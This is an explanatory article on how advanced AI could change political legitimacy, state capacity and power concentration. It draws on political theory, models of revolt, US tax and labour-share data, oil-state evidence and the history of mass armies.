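# Effects of advanced AI on political legitimacy and the concentration of state power

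## Legitimacy, state power and ideology: the ideas needed

Researchers in political science, economics and AI governance study how advanced AI would affect political legitimacy and state power. They mainly ask whether it would make central governments stronger and more widely accepted. They also ask whether it would favour ideologies that put the state or the nation first, and how that would affect human values over the long run. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, and with robots much of the physical work, at least as well as a skilled human. A government's strength is distinct from its acceptance. A government may be able to enforce any order it gives while most of its subjects hate it. Another may have its citizens' trust but fail to collect taxes because it has no register of incomes and too few officials. AI could strengthen either government, by helping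 it watch more people or collect more taxes, without making it more accepted.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, opens with the questions of why people tolerate the power that others hold over them and whether they ought to. The first question concerns descriptive legitimacy, the extent to which people believe that a government has the right to rule, while the second concerns normative legitimacy, which is whether the government has that right regardless of what people believe. For example, a regime that hides its crimes well may have sincere support without having the right to rule.

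Philosophers disagree about what gives a government the right to rule, and their answers lead to different verdicts on a state that relies on AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main positions. John Locke required the consent of the governed and respect for natural law. Thomas Hobbes required only that a sovereign protect its subjects, even if they had promised obedience under threat. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgement would. A state whose AI systems kept everyone safe and gave excellent instructions could satisfy Hobbes and largely satisfy Raz, but it would fail Locke's test if nobody had consented to it.

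Most claims about AI and the state concern descriptive legitimacy, which researchers can measure roughly by asking people, though the answers are less reliable where people are afraid to answer honestly. The political theorist David Beetham objected that people's belief in a government's legitimacy is not enough to make it legitimate; they must also be able to justify its power by their other beliefs (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This objection is strongest where a government can shape opinion about itself.

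Rulers have practical reasons to want this belief. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argued that people who think a government is legitimate comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily escape punishment. Without such beliefs, he wrote, a government is either ineffective or has to turn a liberal society into a police state. Police states have needed large numbers of informers and guards, and AI could change how many they need. Scharpf added that the more a policy interferes with life, liberty or property, the stronger its justification has to be. A state that used AI to interfere more in people's lives would therefore need more legitimacy than it had before.

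### Where acceptance comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber (1919) gave the classic list of grounds for accepting authority in *Politics as a Vocation*: tradition, charisma and legality. Subjects obey a hereditary prince by tradition, because his family has ruled for as long as anyone can remember. Followers obey a prophet, a war leader or a great demagogue because they believe in that person. A taxpayer obeys an inspector because a statute gives the inspector's office that power, whoever holds it. Weber also noted that obedience in practice depends a good deal on fear, hope of reward and interests of every sort, so a quiet population is poor evidence of a legitimate government.

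Modern states derive their legitimacy mostly from legality, which automated administration directly affects. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies undermine the state's right to govern through law when they use AI in ways that weaken reason-giving, records, public participation and appeals. A decision that no one can explain looks arbitrary even when it is correct. The argument is theoretical, and how much citizens mind is a separate empirical question.

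Scharpf divided modern democratic legitimacy differently, into input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy is acceptance based on citizens having a say in decisions, and elections are the clearest example. Output legitimacy, also called performance legitimacy, is acceptance based on results such as growth, safety and good services. An independent central bank relies on output legitimacy. Voters have no say in the interest rate, and they accept the bank's decisions, so far as they do, because they expect it to keep prices stable. Scharpf also counted courts and bills of rights on the output side because they protect the public from misuse of power, which the phrase "performance legitimacy" tends to obscure. He doubted that success on one side could fully make up for failure on the other. Even an independent central bank normally owes its independence to a legislature that could take it away.

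States without free elections have fewer sources of legitimacy. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that a regime that relies on economic growth for its legitimacy is in danger when growth fails. In a democracy, voters can respond to a recession by replacing the government while keeping the constitution.

### Two kinds of state power

The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine negotiation with the groups they rule. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrated the difference with a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, but who has difficulty reaching anyone out of her sight. A modern Western government cannot execute people on a whim, but it can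 tax wages at source, retrieve information on all its residents and enforce its will within a day almost anywhere in the country. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of state, which real states match only roughly.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
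| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann argued that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has gone up and down with no trend. Literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communications all helped states extend their reach. But groups outside the state could use these techniques too, as merchants and churches could with written records, so the techniques did not by themselves shift the balance between state and society. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether it fits this pattern. Mann's history gives little reason to expect more despotism if private groups can use AI as freely as ministries can, but that history is a poor guide if only governments can use AI at full strength.

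Mann treated despotic and infrastructural power as independent in principle but linked in practice. A state that reaches further makes more binding rules, and so is more likely to treat individuals and marginal groups despotically, even in a democracy. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, although it also gives firms and civic groups channels for contesting what the state does. Despotism can also reduce a state's reach. Mann judged that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

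State capacity, a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, is nearly the same as infrastructural power. Researchers often measure it by taxation. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) reports that tax revenue ranges from close to 50 per cent of national income in western and northern Europe to less than 10 per cent in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa. The measure is imperfect because revenue also depends on people's willingness to pay, which may be greater when they consider the state legitimate. If revenue rose after a government adopted AI, the cause could be better enforcement, greater acceptance of the state, or both.

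Power concentration is a fall in the number of people who must agree before anyone can make and enforce major decisions. It can happen without any gain in state capacity, and state capacity can grow without concentrating power. If a tax office gets better software but parliament still sets the rates, for example, capacity rises and power is no more concentrated than before. Even rulers without rivals have needed staff, and Weber observed that pay and honour keep staff loyal. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, argue that AI could weaken rulers' dependence on staff, since a leader could replace generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials with loyal AI systems. Automation could also reduce the leverage that ordinary people have through their labour and military service. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for cases in which a small group severely disempowers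 most people and the arrangement becomes entrenched. Such entrenchment is a form of lock-in, in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Stead and Hobbs describe the routes to this outcome but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson draw a diagram with the power of the state on the vertical axis and the power of society on the horizontal axis. The power of the state means both what state institutions can do and how far the elites who control them can dominate everyone else. The power of society means how well ordinary people can mobilise and how strong their norms against political hierarchy are. The corridor is the strip between the axes where state and society are matched in strength, so that liberty survives.

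Acemoglu and Robinson place despotic states, such as China, above the corridor, where the state is strong and society is weak. They place absent states below it, where society is strong and the state is weak. Their example is the Tiv of Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down men who had acquired too much power. Acemoglu (2015) also gives the example of Lebanon, where religious communities hold power and keep the state weak. People in absent states are not necessarily free. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* describes the "cage of norms", Acemoglu and Robinson's term for the restrictive customs that a society without a state uses to control violence.

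Inside the corridor, state and society both grow stronger by competing. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*; it is unrelated to Mann's beheading queen. When the state takes on more, people organise to control it and then demand more of it. One of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples is the English village of Swallowfield, where in 1596 a group of inhabitants wrote themselves a constitution, promised to meet every month and kept a book of their decisions. None of them was rich enough to appear among the village's taxpayers in 1594, but people like them ran the local state as jurors, constables and overseers of the poor.

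Acemoglu and Robinson also built a mathematical model of the contest. Elites invest in state capacity, society invests in its capacity to organise, and both capacities affect who wins. For both sides, capacity is harder to build below a certain threshold than above it, so a side that starts far behind tends to stay behind. In the model, the most capable states in the long run are those in the corridor, because a state that already dominates society has less reason to keep building capacity.

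The model also implies that the same shock can send countries in different directions. New methods of warfare in early modern Europe increased the demand for strong states everywhere, but Prussia became despotic, Switzerland developed a capable state that answered to its people, and Montenegro hardly built a state at all until the twentieth century. If AI works the same way, its effect will depend on where a country starts. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push societies out of the corridor on either side.

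Three countries can illustrate a theory of this kind but are too few to test it. The diagram's axes also don't measure legitimacy. A despotic state may be popular, and a state in the corridor may be widely resented. The model assumes that society can build its own power through strikes, protests and other collective action, but a strike loses much of its force against an elite that doesn't need the strikers.

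### Statism and nationalism

Statism is the view that the central state should direct most of economic and social life. Nationalism is the view that people owe their highest political loyalty to the nation, and that the nation should have its own state. The two often appear together, but either can exist alone. Shang Yang, whose ideas shaped the Qin state in China in the fourth century BCE, taught a statism that made no appeal to a nation. He held that "when the people are weak, the state is strong", in the translation Acemoglu and Robinson quote, and that the ruler should therefore weaken the people. Estonia after 1991 was nationalist but not statist. Its independence movement put the nation first, and its new governments then sold off state firms and opened the economy to foreign trade.

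Nationalism also affects whether people accept majority rule. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) argued that democratic legitimacy requires a shared sense of "we", because people who lose a vote have to trust the winners to take their welfare into account. Its examples of countries where ethnic, linguistic or religious divisions have weakened that trust include Canada, Belgium and the former Czechoslovakia, while Switzerland has similar divisions without the same trouble. National feeling can therefore support a central state or help break it up, depending on whether the nation and the state coincide.

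AI might push statism and nationalism in different directions. If AI makes central administration and planning work better, it would strengthen the case for statism without any appeal to national feeling. A government that relied on machines for production and defence would also have less need to encourage patriotism in workers and soldiers. But job losses, or fear of a rival country's AI, could strengthen nationalism among citizens who don't want the state to run the economy. These are conjectures, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

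### What AI can do in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems can do a wide range of office work on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, does research on the web, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Much of a government's work is also forms, records and case files. Arguments about surveillance, propaganda and automated administration therefore require little more than the AI of 2026, used more widely and making fewer mistakes. The argument that a state could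 do without its citizens' work and the taxes on it depends on advanced AI in the full sense. To do without soldiers and police, a state would also need large numbers of reliable robots.

### The steps from AI to legitimacy

Most of the proposed mechanisms follow the same steps. AI changes the work a task takes, such as reading a million messages, or a dependence, such as a ruler's need for soldiers. This changes what rulers can do or what citizens want, which then changes what people accept as rightful.

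A security service whose officers must read private messages themselves can follow only a limited number of people. Software that reads all the messages could let the service find the organisers of a protest before it takes place. That would give the state more power, but its legitimacy would rise only if people approved of the result, perhaps because the streets were calmer or because they no longer heard the case against the government. They might instead conclude that the government is afraid of them. Evidence that surveillance has become cheaper does not show which of these will happen.

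*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI may increase authoritarian regimes' dominance without increasing their legitimacy, and could make them less secure in the longer term. Laws usually guide behaviour by threatening punishment, but that threat may not stop autonomous AI agents from acting against the regime, and these agents would lack the loyalty and sense of sacrifice on which strong states have relied. If AI also delivers the economic gains that its developers promise, the regime would have to deal with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

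## When the state no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes

Some researchers expect advanced AI to make it possible for governments to fund and staff themselves without their citizens. Their dependence argument is that states gave people schooling, welfare and votes partly because they needed workers and taxpayers. If AI removes that need, governments have less reason to keep providing these things. Citizens who lose their work are also less of a danger to a government that no longer depends on them than to one that still does.

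### How dependence protects citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep a state working in their interests. They can act on it deliberately, for example by voting. They also influence it without trying, because it can't function without their labour, their taxes and their willingness to obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this second influence may be greater, though it is hard to notice because no state has ever been without it. A government that wants revenue from skilled work has a reason to pay for schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, the paper argues, investment in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.

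AI could weaken the influence citizens get from their work and taxes without anyone planning it. If firms replace workers with AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, a growing share of output, and so of tax revenue, comes from AI and its owners. The government then gains less by educating its people and loses less by ignoring them or cutting back their liberties. Elections may continue, but citizens have fewer ways to make politicians listen between elections. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.

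In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that people with money and power have always needed other people's labour. Feudal lords specialised in violence and needed others to grow their food. Industrial elites in Europe accepted wider voting rights partly because riots and strikes would stop production. Carvalho argues that if AI and humanoid robots do the work, elites will have little material interest in the health or education of everyone else, and no incentive to support a universal basic income.

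Carvalho illustrates the effect on taxes with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, employs people and buys food and services, and the government taxes each of these transactions. Suppose the family converts the factory to make robots, which then farm its land and clean its house. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the government has no transactions to tax. Carvalho presents the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

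The historical part of the argument is open to doubt. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on the origins of public schooling, but her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that states often expanded primary schools after mass violence to teach obedience. A government with that motive might keep running schools after it stopped needing workers, though perhaps not the kind its citizens would choose.

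Pensioners are a harder case for the argument, because rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on their pensions and health care. This spending survives because retired people vote and younger workers expect to be old one day. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. It is less clear that they would still do so if most adults were in that position, since today's pensioners rely on a working majority that expects to retire too.

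### When a revolt pays

People without votes can still strike, riot or revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions*, this threat is what makes elites share money and power. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. Society consists of a rich minority, which rules, and a poor majority. The rich receive a share θ of all income and the poor receive the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's productive capacity. The poor then divide what is left, 1 − μ, and the rich get nothing. The poor gain from a revolt if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

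θ > μ

Suppose total income is 100, the rich receive half of it (θ = 0.5) and a revolt would destroy 40 per cent (μ = 0.4). The poor have 50 before a revolt and would have 60 after it, so their threat is credible, and the rich do better to give something up than to lose everything. If the rich instead receive 90 per cent (θ = 0.9) and a revolt would destroy 95 per cent (μ = 0.95), the poor have 10 before a revolt and would have 5 after it. The rich can then safely ignore the poor, even though this society is far more unequal.

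Automation could raise both θ and μ. It raises θ if income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of AI. It raises μ if production comes to depend on data centres and software that the owners could disable during a revolt, or if fighting automated forces causes more destruction. The effect on the threat of revolt depends on which rises faster. If θ went from 0.5 to 0.9 but μ went only from 0.4 to 0.6, the poor would have 10 before a revolt and 40 after it, and the threat would be stronger than before automation. Nobody yet knows what μ would be in a fully automated economy. It might fall if rebels could take over the machines intact and didn't have to win over the old regime's engineers.

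The assumption that every revolt succeeds also matters. If a revolt succeeds only with probability *p*, and the poor end up with nothing when it fails, they gain on average from revolting only if *p*(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ. With θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the poor need more than an 83 per cent chance of success. With θ = 0.9 and μ = 0.6, they need just over 25 per cent. People with little to lose will accept bad odds, so a very unequal state would need very reliable means of repression.

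The timing of threats explains why elites sometimes extend the vote instead of only handing out money. In the model, the poor can organise only in some years, and the rich have no reason to keep paying them in the others. The poor know this, so they put less trust in promises of future payments. Suppose they can organise this year and value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If they expect to be able to organise in half of all later years, they can count on concessions for 55 per cent of their future, weighted by how much they value each year. If they expect to be able to organise in only one year in ten, the figure is 19 per cent. Extending the vote solves this problem because voting rights are harder to take back than handouts.

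A government that used AI to make revolt rare, but not impossible, might have to concede more when a crisis did come, because its promises would be less convincing. It could stop making concessions only if it removed the threat of revolt altogether.

Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that the condition θ > μ describes what would benefit the poor as a group, whereas individuals decide whether to revolt. Each person who joins a revolt risks a great deal, while those who stay at home share the gains. Most people therefore have a reason to stay at home even when a revolt would benefit them all. On this view, the condition may be necessary for a revolt but is not sufficient.

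Apolte argues that it may not be necessary either, since Lenin and Castro were not poor. If only the participants share the spoils, a small group can gain where the majority would lose. In the second society, where θ = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, seizing what remains of the rich's income would yield 4.5 per cent of the old total. Divided among 1 per cent of the population, that would give each of them 4.5 times the old average income. An automated state might therefore still be at risk from a coup even if it were safe from its people.

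### Taxes on work

The dependence argument holds only if states rely on taxing their citizens' pay, and the US federal government does. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about three quarters of federal tax revenue to labour. Payroll taxes supply roughly 36 per cent of revenue and the individual income tax roughly 49 per cent, but about a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income. The rest of the income tax includes tax on retirement income, so the share that comes from current wages is somewhat below three quarters. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, give a higher figure of 84 per cent for 2024 because they count all individual income tax as a tax on labour.

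Receipts in 2026 follow the same pattern, with taxes on profits not yet replacing taxes on pay. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), the government collected $3,320 billion in the first seven months of the fiscal year. Withheld income and payroll taxes, which come mostly from pay, made up $2,228 billion of this, or 67 per cent. The corporate income tax brought in $197 billion, about 6 per cent of the total and 23 per cent less than a year earlier.

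If paid work disappeared and tax law stayed the same, the U.S. federal government would lose most of its revenue. This does not show that Americans can vote because they pay taxes on their work. By the 1850s most white men in the United States could vote, although the federal government got most of its revenue from customs duties. State and local governments did tax property and needed men for their militias, so some dependence on citizens may still have helped extend the vote.

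A government that lost its taxes on wages might also become independent of its citizens, or it might just become poor. Price and Suresh find that US corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If competition made AI cheap, firms would earn little profit from it and there would be less to tax. Carvalho adds that countries outside the United States would struggle to tax American AI companies, which can move their profits to tax havens.

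Carvalho expects governments in this position to make a deal with the AI industry, which would accept higher taxes on profits and capital in return for considerable power over government spending. The government would then rely on a few very large taxpayers instead of millions of small ones, and the few can bargain much more effectively. This would hurt ordinary citizens, but it wouldn't give the state the freedom that the dependence argument predicts.

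In the short run, AI is more likely to help public finances. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue by 2030, but that the gain would be smaller if more of the income went to capital and less to labour. Iselin told Axios that the government would forgo a lot of revenue unless it substantially changed how it taxes capital (*Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

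### Labour's share of income

By one measure, the shift from labour to capital already seems to be under way in the United States. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The lower share means that other kinds of income, especially corporate profits, have grown faster than pay, not necessarily that pay has fallen.

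The owners of capital did not receive the other half either. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York's analysis for the Tax Foundation think tank, breaks down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, when labour's share was slightly higher.

| Type of income | Cents in each dollar |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
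| Income of proprietors and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Depreciation (replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software) | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, less subsidies | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

DiSalvo and York exclude depreciation and taxes, which are nobody's personal income, and calculate that labour received 68.3 per cent of net income, compared with about 69 per cent in the late 1940s and about 75 per cent in the 1970s. Capital's share rose from about 13 per cent in the late 1940s to 22.6 per cent. More than half of that rise came after 2000, and the largest jump was in 2020 and 2021, before generative AI was in wide use.

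*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an analysis by Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists in Liberty Street Economics, uses another measure and also finds a decline that predates AI. By that measure, labour's share stayed near 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. It fell a further 1.6 percentage points after the pandemic, in a pattern similar to earlier business cycles. AI may now be adding to the decline, but these figures can't show whether it is.

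They don't measure θ either. Many workers own stock through their pension funds, and some of the richest people earn large salaries, so the share of income going to capital and the share going to the rich can move separately. The revolt condition depends on who owns the capital. If most citizens held a good part of the stock in AI companies, labour's share of income could fall a long way without much change in θ.

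*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, denies that the tax base is in danger. It argues that only a large and lasting fall in labour's share of income would erode the tax base, and that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. Past automation supports this view, since people who lost work to machines generally found other work. Carvalho answers that earlier machines replaced physical labour and people moved into jobs that needed thought, whereas AI competes for those jobs too. ITIF's position is reasonable if AI leaves people some tasks they do better, but it is much less convincing for advanced AI, which by definition could also do most of the new jobs.

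### What oil states show

Rentier states already depend little on their citizens' taxes because they draw most of their income from a source such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it depends less on its citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend its revenue on keeping elites and the army loyal.

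*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the effects of advanced AI to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. The rulers of an oil state get their money from oil, so they have little reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies with AI able to replace workers would have the same incentive. They think this can be avoided, and they call for AI tools that make workers more useful and for stronger democratic institutions.

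The evidence for the political side of the resource curse is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. It found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for accountability. It also found signs of a separate mechanism, in which oil money pays for stronger security forces.

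Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Some of their results even pointed to a benefit for democracy. They argued that comparing countries with one another can mislead, because oil-rich countries differ from others in many lasting ways. If a country was autocratic long before anyone found oil there, oil can't be the original cause. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took control of the oil and its profits from foreign companies.

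If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect depends on who receives the money. Profits from AI go first to companies, as oil profits largely did before the 1970s. A government would have to tax those companies heavily, or own them, before it resembled a modern oil state.

Norway is the usual counterexample. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before the country's first big oil discovery in 1969. The state took a large part of the profits. Parliament created a public investment fund in 1990, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule that limits average spending from the fund to its expected return. Norwegians already controlled their government when the money arrived, and they kept that control and continued to pay high taxes.

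But Norway's oil wealth is only a partial test of the dependence argument. Oil revenue replaced some of the taxes Norwegians would otherwise have paid, but not their work in the country's hospitals, offices and shipyards. Advanced AI could replace both, which has not happened in any democracy.

The small Gulf monarchies come closer. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and far outnumber citizens. The economy could largely do without the citizens' labour, yet they receive free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs, though they have little say in government. This is evidence against Carvalho's bleakest scenario, in which elites leave everyone else destitute. It supports the milder claim that a state can look after people it doesn't need without giving them power. But these countries have few citizens and a lot of oil per citizen, so larger countries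 might be less generous.

The Gulf economies can't run without foreign workers, yet these workers can't vote and their employers can replace any one of them. This is a problem for the argument that people gain political rights because the state depends on them. Being needed seems to bring political rights only to people who can also organise and whom the government can't easily deport.

### Voters' legal power and payments from the state

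The Norwegian case suggests a reply to the dependence argument. People who are out of work can still vote, and a parliament they elect can tax the income from AI or take a share in the companies that earn it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying more on taxes on consumption and monopoly profits, and using public funds to invest in AI companies so that the public's income grows with the industry. If voters control this money, it matters less whether anyone needs their labour.

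Acemoglu's model gives the reply some support. In the model, legal power lasts longer than the power to disrupt, so citizens who win the vote during a crisis keep it after the crisis ends. By the same logic, people would do best to secure legal rights to AI income while employers and governments still need them.

The support is limited because the basic version of the model assumes that democracy, once established, is irreversible. Yet Acemoglu's own examples include Argentina, which alternated between democracy and coups in the twentieth century. Kulveit and colleagues would add that governments lose less by taking rights away as citizens contribute less. Legal power depends on officials, judges and soldiers who will enforce the law against a government that breaks it. A long-established democracy with independent courts has a good chance of keeping control of AI income, much better than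 that of a country where the ruling party already chooses the judges.

A basic income funded by AI revenue could make people more independent, since someone who can live without a job can't be silenced by an employer's threat to fire them. But it could also make them loyal to whoever pays them. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The kingdom saw few large protests, but it also put many police on the streets, so the spending may not be the only reason.

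Payments to citizens from AI revenue could make a government more accepted as well as more powerful. That acceptance would be output legitimacy, meaning it would depend on what the government delivers, so a fall in AI revenue would put both the payments and the acceptance at risk.

State payments to citizens are a means of control if an official can cut off a critic. A payment that everyone receives by right offers more protection, but a legislature can change that right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget, though Alaskans could still vote against the politicians responsible.

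Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and most of those in work have government jobs. This support did not make them docile, and for decades they elected a parliament that questioned ministers and blocked laws. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

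## Mass armies, national loyalty and automated force

States have needed citizens as soldiers as well as workers and taxpayers. According to one account of modern history, ordinary people gained political power because states needed them, and some writers expect autonomous weapons to concentrate that power again.

### From the warrior class to the mass army

The account begins with medieval knights, who needed warhorses, armour and years of training. Few people could afford these, so a small class of fighters could dominate everyone else. A peasant could learn to use a musket in weeks, so the size of an army mattered more, and railways later let governments move and feed armies of millions. To win wars, rulers then needed a large part of the male population to fight, and to fight willingly, because reluctant soldiers desert or surrender. In return, rulers offered votes, public services and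 schools that taught children to see themselves as members of a nation.

The historian Harold James gave a version of this account in Project Syndicate in 2023. He wrote that Europe's aristocrats could claim power because they fought, and that their rule lost its legitimacy after they retired to life at court. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution made war democratic, and politics later became democratic too.

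Japan's samurai, a hereditary class of warriors, outlasted the arrival of firearms by centuries. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late 1500s, but the winners of the civil wars disarmed the peasants, and samurai governed the country until 1868. A new government, afraid of the Western powers, introduced universal conscription in 1873. Four years later, an army made up largely of conscripts defeated the last big samurai rebellion. Conscripts were slow to gain the vote in return, because a wealth requirement for male voters lasted until 1925.

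### What the figures on armies show

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They analysed the 443 cases where they had data for a country in a year it was at war.

| Century | Average size of army in wartime | Average share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
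| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that year, great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger than before, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. The share fell by about as much around 1970, when cruise missiles became a practical weapon. Onorato and colleagues argue that governments had less use for millions of men once they could hit distant targets accurately.

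The data show no such jump after 1789, although many scholars trace the mass army to the French Revolution. In August 1793, with foreign armies invading, the revolutionary government declared the *levée en masse*, which made the whole nation liable for the defence of France. Onorato and colleagues describe it as a one-off emergency measure. Napoleon returned to a form of conscription that let rich men pay substitutes to serve for them. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, Eloranta and Hoffman nevertheless hold that the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars changed the nature of warfare. Both views may be right, since wars can become more ambitious without armies becoming permanently larger.

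The railway result is a correlation, and it could arise because governments that expected to fight built more track. Onorato and colleagues answer that such governments tended to nationalise their railways but rarely extended them. The evidence is better for the rise of the mass army than for its decline, because the results depend partly on the two world wars and the great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

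The claim that mass armies led to voting rights is weaker still. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, but until 1918 it gave rich taxpayers' votes far more weight than poor men's. The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China all raised enormous armies without free elections. Britain had given most men the vote by 1884, more than thirty years before it introduced conscription. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but most of those from the South couldn't vote until 1965.

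Some countries did extend the vote during wars fought with conscripts. Britain gave it to nearly all men in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after years of protest that it was drafting men too young to vote. Onorato and colleagues also find that democracies put a larger share of their people under arms, by a little over one percentage point, but that may only mean that people with rights are more willing to fight. Mass armies seem to have pushed rulers to make concessions to ordinary people, but those concessions did not have to include the vote.

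### Why large armies needed nations

*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why the reward often took the form of public services and a national identity. A ruler can motivate a small army with a share of the spoils, but in a mass army each soldier's share is too small. If victory brings in 100 million coins, an army of 20,000 mercenaries gets 5,000 each, which is worth some risk, while an army of two million conscripts gets 50 each.

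A ruler with a large army therefore needs a reward that doesn't shrink as the army grows. In the model, soldiers fight harder if a conqueror would take away or change schools, health care or laws that they value. People who share a language and culture agree more about which services they want, so the ruler also gains by making the population more alike.

Alesina and colleagues distinguish positive nationalism, which teaches people to value their own country, from negative nationalism, which teaches them to hate the enemy. Positive nationalism works best alongside good public services, while rulers can use negative nationalism in place of them. Governments that raise little tax tend to choose the negative kind, which costs less and lets the elite keep more of the revenue.

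The history fits the model reasonably well. In 1917, Lloyd George announced housing and health reforms to follow the First World War. Nazi propaganda promised the "biggest welfare state in the world" if Germany won, and wartime Japan set up health insurance and pension schemes. European governments devoted about 60 per cent of their spending to defence, courts and police between 1850 and 1870, but only about 30 per cent between 1920 and 1938. Growing electorates and industrial cities also pushed governments towards welfare, so war was not the only cause. Still, dictatorships and democracies made similar promises to their soldiers, which suggests that mass armies did more to promote welfare and national feeling than to promote elections.

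### When machines do the fighting

Autonomous weapons would reverse this history. A government that can fight with machines has less reason to share power with the people who used to fight for it, and James concluded in 2023 that power was already moving away from the people. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that weapons have become so expensive that only states with wide popular support have been able to afford enough of them. On its account, a state's strength may no longer depend on its popularity if automated factories can make smart weapons cheaply.

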